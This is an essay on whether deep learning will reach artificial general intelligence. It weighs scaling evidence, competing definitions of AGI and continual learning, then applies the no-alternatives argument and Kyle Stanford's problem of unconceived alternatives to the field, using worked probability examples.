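# Unconceived alternatives and the confidence that deep learning will reach general intelligence

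## What it means to say that deep learning will reach general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people at most cognitive tasks. The leading AI companies are trying to build it with deep learning, a method in which large networks of simple computing units learn from data, and many researchers and investors expect them to succeed. This confidence rests partly on measured progress, and partly on the fact that people in the field see no other approach that works as well and no obstacle that would stop this one. Philosophers of science object to the second kind of reasoning because scientists have often failed to think of the theory that later replaced their own. How far the objection applies to AI depends on what counts as deep learning, what counts as general intelligence, and what "will reach" means.

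### How current systems work

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the layer above. What the network has learned is stored in the weights, also called parameters. Engineers train the network by a procedure called gradient descent. They run it on examples, measure the error of its output, and calculate for every weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. They then shift all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat the process an enormous number of times. The perceptron, an early ancestor of these networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, had very few layers, while deep learning uses many.

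A large language model (LLM) is a deep network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer repeatedly updates its representation of each token with information from other tokens in the passage, and training determines which tokens are relevant to which. The model can therefore use a name to interpret a pronoun several pages later.

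Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The task is narrow, but doing it well on a chemistry textbook requires some knowledge of chemistry. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to whether its attempts earn a reward. At first the rewards mostly reflected human preferences. Increasingly they come from tasks a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests or solving a mathematical problem with a known answer. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, credits this kind of practice with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. The weights stay fixed after training, so conversations with a released model don't change them.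 The model can still use the text currently available to it, called its context window, and can even pick up a new task from a few examples there.

Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters with much the same method. The best-known early case for its importance is Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, prompted by OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. GPT-3 had a similar design to GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. It could learn new tasks from examples in its prompt, an ability that nobody had built in. Its prediction error also stayed roughly on the curve followed by smaller models. This curve is a power law, L ≈ aC^(−b), where L is the error and C is the computation, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the error by the same fraction, 10^(−b). If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the computation removes about 11% of the error. Gwern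 concluded from these results that intelligence may need nothing more than simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at sufficient scale. The curve alone does not establish this, because it predicts only the error at guessing text, and Gwern conceded that nobody knew which abilities each further reduction would bring.

### What counts as general intelligence

As of December 2026, AI outperforms most people on many hard intellectual tasks but still fails at much ordinary work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test closer to office routine. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar environment without instructions,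 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof and that the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that it had arrived, but neither named a definition or a test.

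Whether deep learning will reach general intelligence can depend on how general intelligence is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance at work, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, weight them equally, and test models with adapted versions of the tasks psychologists give people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Without progress on that ability, a model with full marks on the other nine would score 90%.

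In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using several families of definitions. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Psychometric definitions, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, did not, nor did definitions based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Economic definitions could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing labor. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result may well have changed the verdict on skill acquisition. The definitions would still disagree after such updates because they measure different things.

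Some definitions also assume a view of how intelligence must work. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet. By that standard, an LLM falls short because of how it learned, regardless of what it can do. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has expressed a view that fits neither position. Kellogg (2025) quotes him as saying that "a human being is not an AGI", since any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning it as needed.

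A definition of AGI should not mention a particular method if we want to use it to judge whether that method can produce AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists ten cognitive faculties and considers what a system can accomplish, whatever the mechanism. Matching people at most cognitive tasks is also a method-neutral standard, but it is loose because it doesn't specify which people to compare the system with or how many tasks it may fail.

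### Three levels of "the current paradigm"

In this debate, a paradigm is the shared method by which developers build the leading AI systems, but people define it more or less broadly. A narrow definition covers only large language models, which are transformers pretrained on human text and then trained with reinforcement learning. A broader one covers all of deep learning, including networks that learn to play games by trial and error without any text. The broadest covers any system that acquires its abilities from data or experience. Even this definition excludes the older practice of writing rules by hand, as researchers did in the 1970s when they questioned doctors about bacterial infections and coded the answers as hundreds of if-then statements.

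Continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after release, shows how much depends on the boundary. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, compare present LLMs to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. Training the released model further on new data is the obvious remedy, but it often leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which weight changes for a new task destroy what older tasks needed.

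Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, doubts that closing the gap requires a break with current methods. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining, reinforcement learning and learning within the context window "may just be enough", because a million tokens of context already hold what a person would need days or weeks to read. He considers longer contexts an engineering problem. Patel was unconvinced and replied that programming suits such models because the code itself serves as a written memory of the project, which few other jobs have. A video editor's feel for an audience, he said, builds up over six months and is not in any file that a model could read. Even if Patel is right, the remedy could be modest. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of research since 2020, divides continual learning into continual pretraining, continual fine-tuning and continual alignment,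 which are the familiar stages of LLM training continued over time.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks LLMs cannot learn on the job however large they grow, according to Patel's summary in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. He expects a new architecture to supply that ability, which would eliminate the separate training phase and make LLMs obsolete. That would end "the current paradigm" if the phrase means LLMs, but if Sutton's own program worked, it would be another success for deep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a conversation with the two founders of Oak Lab, the proposed cure for catastrophic forgetting draws on continual backprop, their modification of the standard way of computing weight changes in a neural network. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning.

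The word "paradigm" in a paper is weak evidence that its method departs from deep learning. Behrouz and Mirrokni use the word for their method, in which parts of a network update at different speeds, so that memory ranges from the fleeting context to the fixed weights. Their test system, Hope, predicted text better than standard transformers in their experiments, but it is still a neural network that learns by reducing error.

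*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that inspected its graded answers, reasoned about why it had failed and edited its own weights without gradient descent. Its accuracy on problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 points. This result is harder to classify. The system is plainly an LLM, so little has changed at the narrow level. But gradient descent is close to the core of what people mean by deep learning, and this last step of learning did not use it. A change can therefore be small at the narrow level and large at the wider one, the reverse of Sutton's case.

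Continual learning also may not be one problem with one solution. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a small model, Qwen3-8B, which had to learn tool use, financial questions and biology in sequence and, in a separate test, absorb facts that had changed on Wikipedia. One method that only rewrote the model's instructions improved finance performance by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared once the model moved on to biology. Methods that trained the model partly on its own earlier outputs preserved old skills better but were slow to replace outdated facts, which reinforcement learning did best. Frontier models are far larger and may behave differently. But if some kinds of adaptation need only good written instructions and others need new weights, scaling could deliver the first kind while the second still requires a method that does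 not yet exist.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Deep learning will reach general intelligence" can mean that the current paradigm is able to reach AGI (the sufficiency claim), that it will get there first if anyone builds AGI (the first-arrival claim), or that no other approach can reach AGI (the necessity claim). Suppose "the current paradigm" means LLMs, and the only rival is a network that learns purely from its own trial and error. The dates in the table are invented.

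| What would happen | Sufficiency | First arrival | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs reach AGI in 2032; the rival would reach it in 2040 | true | true | false |
| The rival reaches AGI in 2032; LLMs would reach it in 2040 | true | false | false |
| The rival reaches AGI in 2032; LLMs never would | false | false | false |
| No method ever reaches AGI | false | true, but empty | true, but empty |

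Necessity implies first arrival, because if only one paradigm can reach general intelligence, no other can reach it sooner. First arrival does not imply necessity, and sufficiency implies neither. The answers also depend on how broadly "the current paradigm" is defined. The rival in the table is a deep network, so if the phrase means deep learning, the rival's success in the second and third rows counts as deep learning's success, and every "false" under sufficiency and first arrival in those rows becomes "true".

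People who seem to disagree are sometimes defending different claims. The article in Transformer suggests that LLMs may reach AGI before any alternative matures. This first-arrival claim could be true even if a better method turned up later. The article also raises the possibility that LLMs will fall short of AGI but become good enough researchers to invent their successor. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, describes this scenario in the article but thinks it is unlikely to happen soon. If LLMs did invent a successor that reached AGI, and it was not an LLM, the first-arrival claim would be false for LLMs even though they had done the decisive research. For alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, the first-arrival claim has the most immediate consequences because it concerns the kind of system that safety methods will have to handle first.

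Seeing no obstacle to deep learning bears mainly on whether it is sufficient for general intelligence, while seeing no rival bears mainly on whether it will get there first and whether it is necessary. Accepting a conclusion because all its known competitors have been ruled out is called eliminative inference, and it is only as good as the list of competitors. An unconceived alternative is a serious rival that nobody has thought of yet, so it cannot be on the list. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that the history of science is full of them.

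## The argument that no rival and no obstacle is in sight

People who expect the current paradigm to reach AGI usually rule out two threats to it: a rival that gets there first and an obstacle that stops it. They rarely write the reasoning out in full. The argument about rivals supports the first-arrival claim:

1. Researchers have looked for ways to build general intelligence for about seventy years.
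2. None of the other approaches they have found works nearly as well as the current paradigm.
3. If a serious rival existed, they would probably have found it.
4. So there is probably no serious rival, and if anyone builds AGI, the current paradigm will probably reach it first.

The argument about obstacles supports the sufficiency claim:

1. The current paradigm has improved steadily as developers have scaled it up.
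2. No known obstacle will stop it short of AGI.
3. If such an obstacle existed, someone would probably have identified it.
4. So the current paradigm can probably reach AGI.

Most people leave the third premise unstated, but both conclusions depend on it. A failed search is good evidence that there was nothing to find only if the search would probably have succeeded if there had been something to find. This reasoning is older than the success of deep learning. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon treated the lack of competing hypotheses as evidence for symbolic AI, which works by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules.

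Gwern used both arguments in 2020. On rivals, Gwern wrote that deep learning had caused a "mass extinction of alternative approaches" throughout machine learning, and mocked critics of scaling for preferring methods that don't work. On obstacles, Gwern listed earlier doubts about whether training on text could produce intelligence: there might not be enough text in the world, models might need to be many orders of magnitude larger, they might absorb more and more facts without learning to reason, or abstraction might require an entirely different architecture. Gwern concluded from GPT-3 that the method would have worked all along with enough computation and data. But GPT-3 could rule out these problems only up to its own level of ability, and the amount of text that was enough for GPT-3 may be too little for AGI.

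Gwern's history of the field also gives a reason to doubt that researchers would recognize a serious rival. By Gwern's account, everyone who really believed in deep learning in 2010 would have fit into a moderate-sized conference room. Most experts asked that year to list the serious approaches to general intelligence would have left out deep learning, which went on to dominate.

### Why Google DeepMind expects the paradigm to continue

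Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. They define AGI more demandingly than usual, as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan assumes that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future, which they call "current paradigm continuation". They cite the paradigm's strong record, the lack of any "obviously insurmountable barriers" to progress in the near future, and the lack of competitors that show similar promise.

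They also assume that AI progress will not stop at the human level, because they see no "fundamental blockers" there. Part of their evidence is that they looked for principled arguments that progress would end once AI matched the most capable people, and found none. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal" and acknowledge that such arguments may exist.

Shah and colleagues consider whether progress in the current paradigm might stall before AI becomes dangerous, or whether a new paradigm might replace it. Their argument against a stall is that more computation, more data and better algorithms have driven past progress, that all three trends can plausibly continue at historical rates until 2030, and that they will keep making AI more capable. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the computation needed to reach a fixed level of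 performance in language modeling halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Shah and colleagues base their claim about 2030 on a 2024 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who asked whether anyone could carry out a training run with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 by that year. Sevilla's team examined electrical power, chips, training data, and the minimum time that each training step takes in a very large network, and concluded that none of these would prevent such a run. This straightforward argument by elimination is fairly convincing for physical inputs, since engineers know what a data center needs. The claim that more inputs will keep producing more capable AI is harder to check in this way. Shah and colleagues support it mainly with the past record and say that a break in the pattern would be surprising, though possible. An unconceived obstacle, a limit that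 nobody has yet identified, could cause such a break.

Shah and colleagues argue against the current paradigm being replaced, first because it has a head start. Companies have built data centers for it, and universities have trained a large workforce in its methods. As long as it keeps progressing, investors have little reason to pay for unproven alternatives that may take much longer to produce results. Finally, Shah and colleagues know of no alternative, mature or even at an early stage, that comes close to competing with it. They concede that this last point is not decisive, because there have been many paradigm shifts in history and they cannot claim to know everything that AI developers are doing.

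The assumption is safer than it may sound because Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly. Their definition includes any approach that scales up computation and data, uses learning and search to turn them into abilities, and improves its algorithms along the way. Their examples of real alternatives are systems that hardly learn and "mind uploading", the copying of a human brain into a computer. Under this definition, a new learning algorithm that made LLMs obsolete could still count as a continuation of the paradigm. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for learning machines in general than for LLMs.

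Their reasons are also in tension. The head start and the flow of money make it more likely that the current paradigm will arrive first, whether or not a better approach exists. But they also make the absence of mature rivals weaker evidence that no good alternative exists. If a promising idea would struggle to attract researchers and funding, we should expect few developed alternatives even if there are several good ones. Shah and colleagues do mention that the growing cost of frontier training increases the reward for finding a cheaper method, but they still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment.

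### "Someone would have already found it"

A common argument that deep learning has no rival is that a much better way to build AI would be worth a fortune, so if one existed, someone would already have found it. Steven Byrnes, who expects that LLMs will never reach AGI and that a learning algorithm closer to the brain's will, replies to this argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in very profitable technologies. But he lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He adds that in science, people were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

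These examples show that a valuable idea can go unnoticed for a long time, but not how often this happens. The suitcase is also a weak comparison, since nobody spent billions of dollars looking for a better one. Causal inference is a closer comparison, because many able people needed the missing idea and failed to find it.

Byrnes's main example is the human brain. He holds that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that enabled people to invent farming, science and computers without any redesign. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how it works, and they still disagree. If he is right, at least one powerful learning algorithm exists that nobody has written down. This is a strong reason to reject the necessity claim but a weaker reason to reject the first-arrival claim, because a method can exist in nature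 long before engineers can copy it.

The market argument is more plausible as a claim about warning signs than about finished inventions. A new paradigm would probably work badly at first but might still be useful in combination with LLMs, and companies would notice and invest in it well before it reached AGI. The absence of any such early version would then be evidence that no new paradigm will reach AGI in the next few years, even if a better one exists. Byrnes expects much less warning. He guesses that once his preferred kind of AI does anything impressive, it will need between zero and 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in essentially every domain. He bases that guess mostly on his belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which he infers from the brain.

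So far, researchers looking for something better than the transformer have found several designs that do about as well. Gwern thought that recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory, would probably have worked too, and that the transformer's main advantage was efficiency. Shah and colleagues note that in image recognition, transformers overtook the older convolutional networks only when the training data grew far beyond a million pictures. Newer designs such as state-space models, which also keep a running memory, come close to transformers of similar size, and Behrouz and Mirrokni found in their own tests that their Hope design did better than standard transformers. None of these has clearly displaced the transformer. The choice of design still matters, because it changes how much performance a given amount of computation yields. Byrnes points out that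 transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, have different scaling curves.

All of these designs are deep networks. They count against the idea that only the transformer could work, but they slightly strengthen the case for deep learning as a whole, because its success does not seem to depend on one lucky design.

### A probability model of the failed search

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, used probability theory to work out when a long, failed search for rivals to a theory is evidence for it. One of their motivating cases was string theory, a proposed unified theory of physics. Physicists cannot yet test it, but many trust it, partly because they have found no alternative.

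String theory does not predict how many other theories physicists will think of, so their failure to think of one can support it only indirectly. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, illustrate this kind of support with an everyday case. Yellow fingers are evidence of heart disease, although neither causes the other, because smoking can cause both. In the no-alternatives argument, the number of alternatives that exist takes the place of smoking. If there are few, scientists are less likely to find one, and the theory they already have is more likely to be right.

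The model has four variables. They carry over from theories to the first-arrival claim if we assume that someone does build AGI.

| Variable | For a scientific theory | For the first-arrival claim |
|---|---|---|
| T | The theory fits all past and future observations | The current paradigm is the first to reach AGI |
| F | Scientists have found no alternative | Researchers have found no serious rival |
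| Y | How many alternatives exist, found or not | How many serious rivals exist, found or not |
| D | How difficult it is to find one | How difficult it is to find one |

D covers how hard the problem is and the skill and resources of the people working on it. Y counts rivals but not obstacles, so the model does not directly cover the sufficiency claim.

The argument depends heavily on what counts as an alternative. Dawid and colleagues leave this largely to the scientists in each field, but they exclude theories that differ only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter. They also point out that scientists often make the argument about a general principle. From the 1980s, particle physicists believed that only the Higgs mechanism could account for the data on particles. They therefore expected the Large Hadron Collider to find signs of it, although they did not particularly trust any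 one model of how it worked. Similarly, someone can be confident that deep learning will reach general intelligence without being confident that the transformer will.

The definition of a serious rival can also guarantee that we find none. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, objects that any theory has "no alternatives" under suitable assumptions, which may be wrong. If a serious rival to LLMs must match them on today's benchmarks, no approach in its early stages can qualify.

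The proof requires five assumptions:

- **A1.** Once we know Y, learning F does not change the probability of T.
- **A2.** Y and D are independent, so knowing how many alternatives exist gives no information about how difficult the search is.
- **A3.** Finding nothing does not become more likely as the number of alternatives grows, or less likely as the difficulty grows.
- **A4.** T does not become more likely as the number of alternatives grows.
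- **A5.** There are at least two possible values of Y for which the smaller one makes T strictly more likely and, at some level of difficulty, also makes F strictly more likely.

Dawid and colleagues use these to prove that P(T | F) > P(T), which means learning that the search has failed makes the theory more probable.

The proof compares every possible number of alternatives with every other. Let yᵢ be the probability that there are i alternatives and dⱼ the probability that the difficulty is j. Let tᵢ be the probability of T given i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ the probability of F given i alternatives and difficulty j. With A1 and A2, some algebra gives

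P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ),

where the sum runs over all values of i, j and k. If i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative, because fewer alternatives never make T or F less likely. If i is larger than k, neither bracket can be positive, and their product is still at least zero. A5 ensures that at least one product is strictly positive. The whole sum is then positive, so T and F occur together more often than they would by chance, which is what the theorem states.

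The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it. But it guarantees only that the probability rises. The rise may be tiny, and for AI its size matters more than its existence. Rovelli holds that only empirical evidence can confirm a theory in the ordinary sense of giving very strong grounds for it. Dardashti and Hartmann answer that they use "confirm" in a weaker sense, in which a theory whose probability goes from 1% to 5% has gained confirmation, though nobody should accept it yet.

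### How much the failed search is worth

A small example shows what the size depends on. Suppose that AGI will arrive, and that the number of serious rivals, Y, is equally likely to be 0 or 3. Suppose also that the current paradigm and every rival are equally likely to reach AGI first. The probability of T is then 1/(Y + 1), which is 1 with no rivals and 0.25 with three. Before we learn anything about the search, the probability of T is the average of these values, 0.625.

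Now suppose that the search is easy, so that researchers had a 0.5 chance of finding each rival that exists. If there are no rivals, they are certain to find nothing. If there are three, they find nothing with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Bayes' rule then gives

P(T | F) = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.125 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.125) ≈ 0.917.

If researchers had only a 0.1 chance of finding each rival, they would probably find none even if all three existed.

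| Search | Chance of finding nothing if three rivals exist | Chance of no rivals, after the failed search | Chance of T, after the failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (0.5 for each rival) | 0.125 | 0.889 | 0.917 |
| Hard (0.1 for each rival) | 0.729 | 0.578 | 0.684 |
| Easy or hard, equally likely | 0.427 | 0.701 | 0.776 |

The same failure raises T by 29 percentage points after an easy search and by 6 after a hard one. When we don't know which kind of search it was, the failure also raises the probability that it was hard from 0.5 to 0.606. Dawid and colleagues recognize this as a weakness of the argument. Scientists may have found no alternative because there is none, or because the problem is too difficult for the science of their day, and the failed search can support the second explanation more than it supports the theory. This happens in the example if we use more extreme chances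 of finding each rival, 0.9 in an easy search and 0.01 in a hard one. T then rises from 0.625 to 0.755, while the probability of a hard search rises more, from 0.5 to 0.663.

The failure to find a rival is therefore strong evidence only if the search was good. Dardashti and Hartmann add that scientists must have tried to explore the range of possible theories, which physicists do not commonly do. They suggest that physicists may have to develop more competing theories before they can rely on the argument. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, likewise holds that taking this kind of evidence seriously is a reason to pursue alternative research programs, not to suppress them.

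AI research falls well short of this standard if Shah and colleagues are right about where the money and expertise go. Researchers have been searching for seventy years, but for much of that time they lacked the computation to test their ideas properly, and most of the recent spending has gone into improving one family of methods. Oriti (2017) writes in *No alternative to proliferation* that cautious scientists usually claim only that their theory is the "best among the alternatives". The evidence about AI supports a claim of that strength for deep learning, which is a good reason to work on it but only a modest reason to think that nothing better exists.

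Byrnes's argument from the brain would weaken the inference further. If the cortex runs a different learning algorithm, and that algorithm counts as a serious rival, then Y, the number of rivals, cannot be 0. If Y is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and the other assumptions stay the same, T starts at 0.375, and a failed easy search raises it only to 0.45. No search could raise T above 0.5, because at least one equal rival would remain.

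### Objections to the model

Frederik Herzberg, who commented on an early version of the model, questioned the assumption that the number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of finding them. Dawid and colleagues make the two independent by definition, since D includes only influences on the search that are unrelated to the number of alternatives. In practice the two may well be related, because when researchers understand a subject poorly, many approaches may remain open and they may have little idea how to find them.

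This kind of dependence can reverse the conclusion. Suppose again that there are either one or three rivals, but that the search is easy if there is one and hard if there are three. Researchers then find nothing with probability 0.5 if there is one rival and 0.729 if there are three. Their failure makes three rivals more likely, and T falls from 0.375 to 0.352. The theorem can hold without independence, but it requires that finding nothing be less likely overall when there are more rivals. In a young field like AI, that condition needs to be argued for.

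van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, makes a more basic objection, that the proof begs the question. Dawid and colleagues want to convince empiricists, who think only observations within a theory's subject matter can support it. But A4 and A5 already make the theory's probability depend on how many alternatives it has, and an empiricist has no reason to grant that. Dawid and colleagues argue that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the true theory, so they are more likely to have picked it if there are few to choose from. van Basshuysen replies that scientists do not pick theories at random. The natural way to make the probability depend on the number of alternatives is the principle of indifference, which gives every candidate the same chance. He finds it unreasonable to treat a theory that people hold for good reasons as no more likely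 than hypotheses they know nothing about.

He also offers a counterexample in which ten hypotheses each have a probability of 0.1 and the first five imply some background claim. When the first hypothesis drops out, the background claim becomes less likely, and he concludes that the other four hypotheses that imply it should each fall to about 0.099, even though there are fewer alternatives. This calculation counts the same information twice, because removing the first hypothesis in the standard way already lowers the probability of the background claim from 0.5 to 0.444, and raises that of each remaining hypothesis to 0.111. His final probabilities also add up to slightly more than 1. The charge of begging the question does not depend on this example.

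That charge has less force against the first-arrival claim than against a claim about physics. The chance of winning a race depends on the number of serious competitors, whereas the truth of a physical theory doesn't depend on how many other theories people could write down. An empiricist can therefore accept A4 for AI without any special view about evidence. The objection to equal chances is more damaging. The current paradigm has a record of success, trained people and working data centers, while an undiscovered rival has none of these. If we give the current paradigm a 0.7 chance of arriving first even when three rivals exist, T starts at 0.85, and the failed search raises it to 0.967 if the search was easy and to 0.874 if it was hard. Most of the confidence now comes from the current paradigm's own strengths, and the failed search adds little.

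A race to AGI also violates A1. Even if we knew that exactly three rivals existed, learning that nobody had found them by 2026 would make the current paradigm more likely to reach AGI first, because each rival would start later. The current paradigm benefits in the same way if rivals are hard to find. In physics, that difficulty weakens the argument because it offers another explanation for why nobody has found a rival. In AI, it also weakens the evidence that no rival exists, but it delays any rivals that do exist, so the claim that the current paradigm will get there first can be more secure than the claim that there is nothing better to find. This advantage would shrink if AGI took a long time to build, or if AI tools made new learning algorithms much easier to discover.

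### The appeal to past successes

The results also depend on the prior probability that there are few rivals. If the prior probability of no rivals is 0.05, instead of the 0.5 in the original example, the probability of T starts at 0.288. A failed search then raises it to 0.472 if the search was easy, but only to 0.30 if it was hard. Tushar Menon holds in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the argument can be significant only if people choose these priors implausibly. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that we can plausibly assume the priors it needs in a research field that has been successful.

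Dawid and colleagues had sketched the reason in their original paper, calling it the "meta-inductive argument". Finding a theory that correctly predicts new observations is much harder than finding one that fits existing data, yet scientists in some research programs have done it repeatedly. If many theories had fitted the data equally well each time, the scientists would have been unlikely to keep choosing one that later passed its tests. Their success suggests that there were few alternatives. We can then start by assuming that a similar theory from the same program also has few alternatives. Dawid and colleagues call their account informal and "at best a partial justification" for giving the no-alternatives argument practical weight.

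Dawid also appeals to unexpected explanatory coherence, in which a theory developed to explain one thing turns out to explain another. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), he finds the case for an untested theory convincing only when it rests on at least two of these three kinds of argument, and preferably all three.

Shah and colleagues cite deep learning's successes in speech recognition, image recognition, Go and protein structure prediction, where general methods that used more computation overtook specialized ones. Deep learning methods have also worked on problems they were not developed for. The transformer, for example, was developed for translation and now also processes images. String theory had no comparable record of passing tests when physicists made the no-alternatives argument for it.

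But a technology's success is weaker evidence against alternatives than a physical theory's. When a physical theory keeps making correct predictions, this suggests that few other theories would have done so, because theories that disagree about an observation cannot all be right. Several technologies, however, can succeed at the same task. A long series of safe bridges built to one design does not show that other designs would fall down. Deep learning's record is direct evidence that the method works on a wide range of tasks, and it makes success on further tasks more likely. It is much weaker evidence about how many other methods would have worked as well or better, and the no-alternatives argument depends on that number.

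## Why the best rival may be one that nobody has thought of

We can't count the rivals that nobody has thought of, but we can check how often past researchers missed a serious one. Kyle Stanford did this for the natural sciences in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He concluded that scientists have missed serious alternatives so regularly that they are probably missing some today. His argument is about theories of nature, and parts of it change when the rivals are ways of building something.

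### Stanford's argument

Eliminative inference works well when the list of options is complete. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth is the killer. But if a sixth person was hiding in the attic, clearing the four no longer settles the matter. Stanford's argument is that fundamental science often has someone in the attic:

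1. Eliminative inference is reliable only if the true answer is among the options considered.
2. In fundamental science, researchers have repeatedly ruled out every option but one while failing to think of a serious alternative, often the one that their successors adopted.
3. Researchers today are probably in the same position.
4. So we should not believe today's fundamental theories insofar as they rest on eliminative inference.

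Stanford uses "fundamental theories" to mean theories about things that are hard to investigate directly, such as the constitution of matter, the remote history of the Earth and the smallest workings of the body. He accepts that eliminative inference is trustworthy in much of ordinary life, where people usually know the options.

The first premise goes back at least to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, as Stanford explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. In the nineteenth century, physicists disagreed about whether light was a stream of particles or a wave. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light is faster in air. Many physicists thought this settled the dispute in favor of waves. Duhem replied that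 even if the experiment had refuted the particle theory, it could not prove the wave theory unless light had to be one or the other, and he asked, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Physicists now describe light with quantum mechanics, which fits neither theory.

Bas van Fraassen later raised a similar objection to inference to the best explanation, in which people accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its competitors do. The winner may only be the best of a bad lot. Van Fraassen presented this only as a possibility, which is easy to dismiss. Philip Kitcher, for example, responded to such worries by asking for an actual rival and promising to consider whether it was serious. Stanford's second premise is meant to answer people like Kitcher. If a rival has usually existed even when scientists could not name one, then being unable to name one now gives them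 little reason to think there isn't one.

Stanford also avoids more extreme forms of doubt. He sets aside Descartes's evil demon, who could be deceiving us about everything, and he doesn't think anyone has shown that most theories have rivals that would match them on every possible observation. His alternatives only have to fit the evidence available so far about as well as the accepted theory does. Later evidence can decide between the two, but by then scientists may face the same problem with the new theory. His examples include the sequence from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's. He holds that the evidence for each theory also strongly supported the later ones, which nobody had yet conceived.

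Stanford's argument is easy to confuse with an older argument from history, the pessimistic induction, which holds that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. Magnus finds that the older argument is a generalization about theories, while Stanford's is about the people who think of them. A defender of modern science can therefore answer the pessimistic induction by saying that today's theories have passed much harder tests than earlier ones did. To answer Stanford, she has to say that today's scientists are better than their predecessors at thinking of every serious option, and a theory's excellent test results are no evidence of that.

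Stanford's argument is also narrower than the pessimistic induction, which covers every successful theory. It applies only to beliefs that depend on eliminating competitors. Some of the confidence in deep learning comes instead from watching models improve as developers scale them up, and Stanford's argument does not directly apply to that part.

### Can the successful parts of a theory survive?

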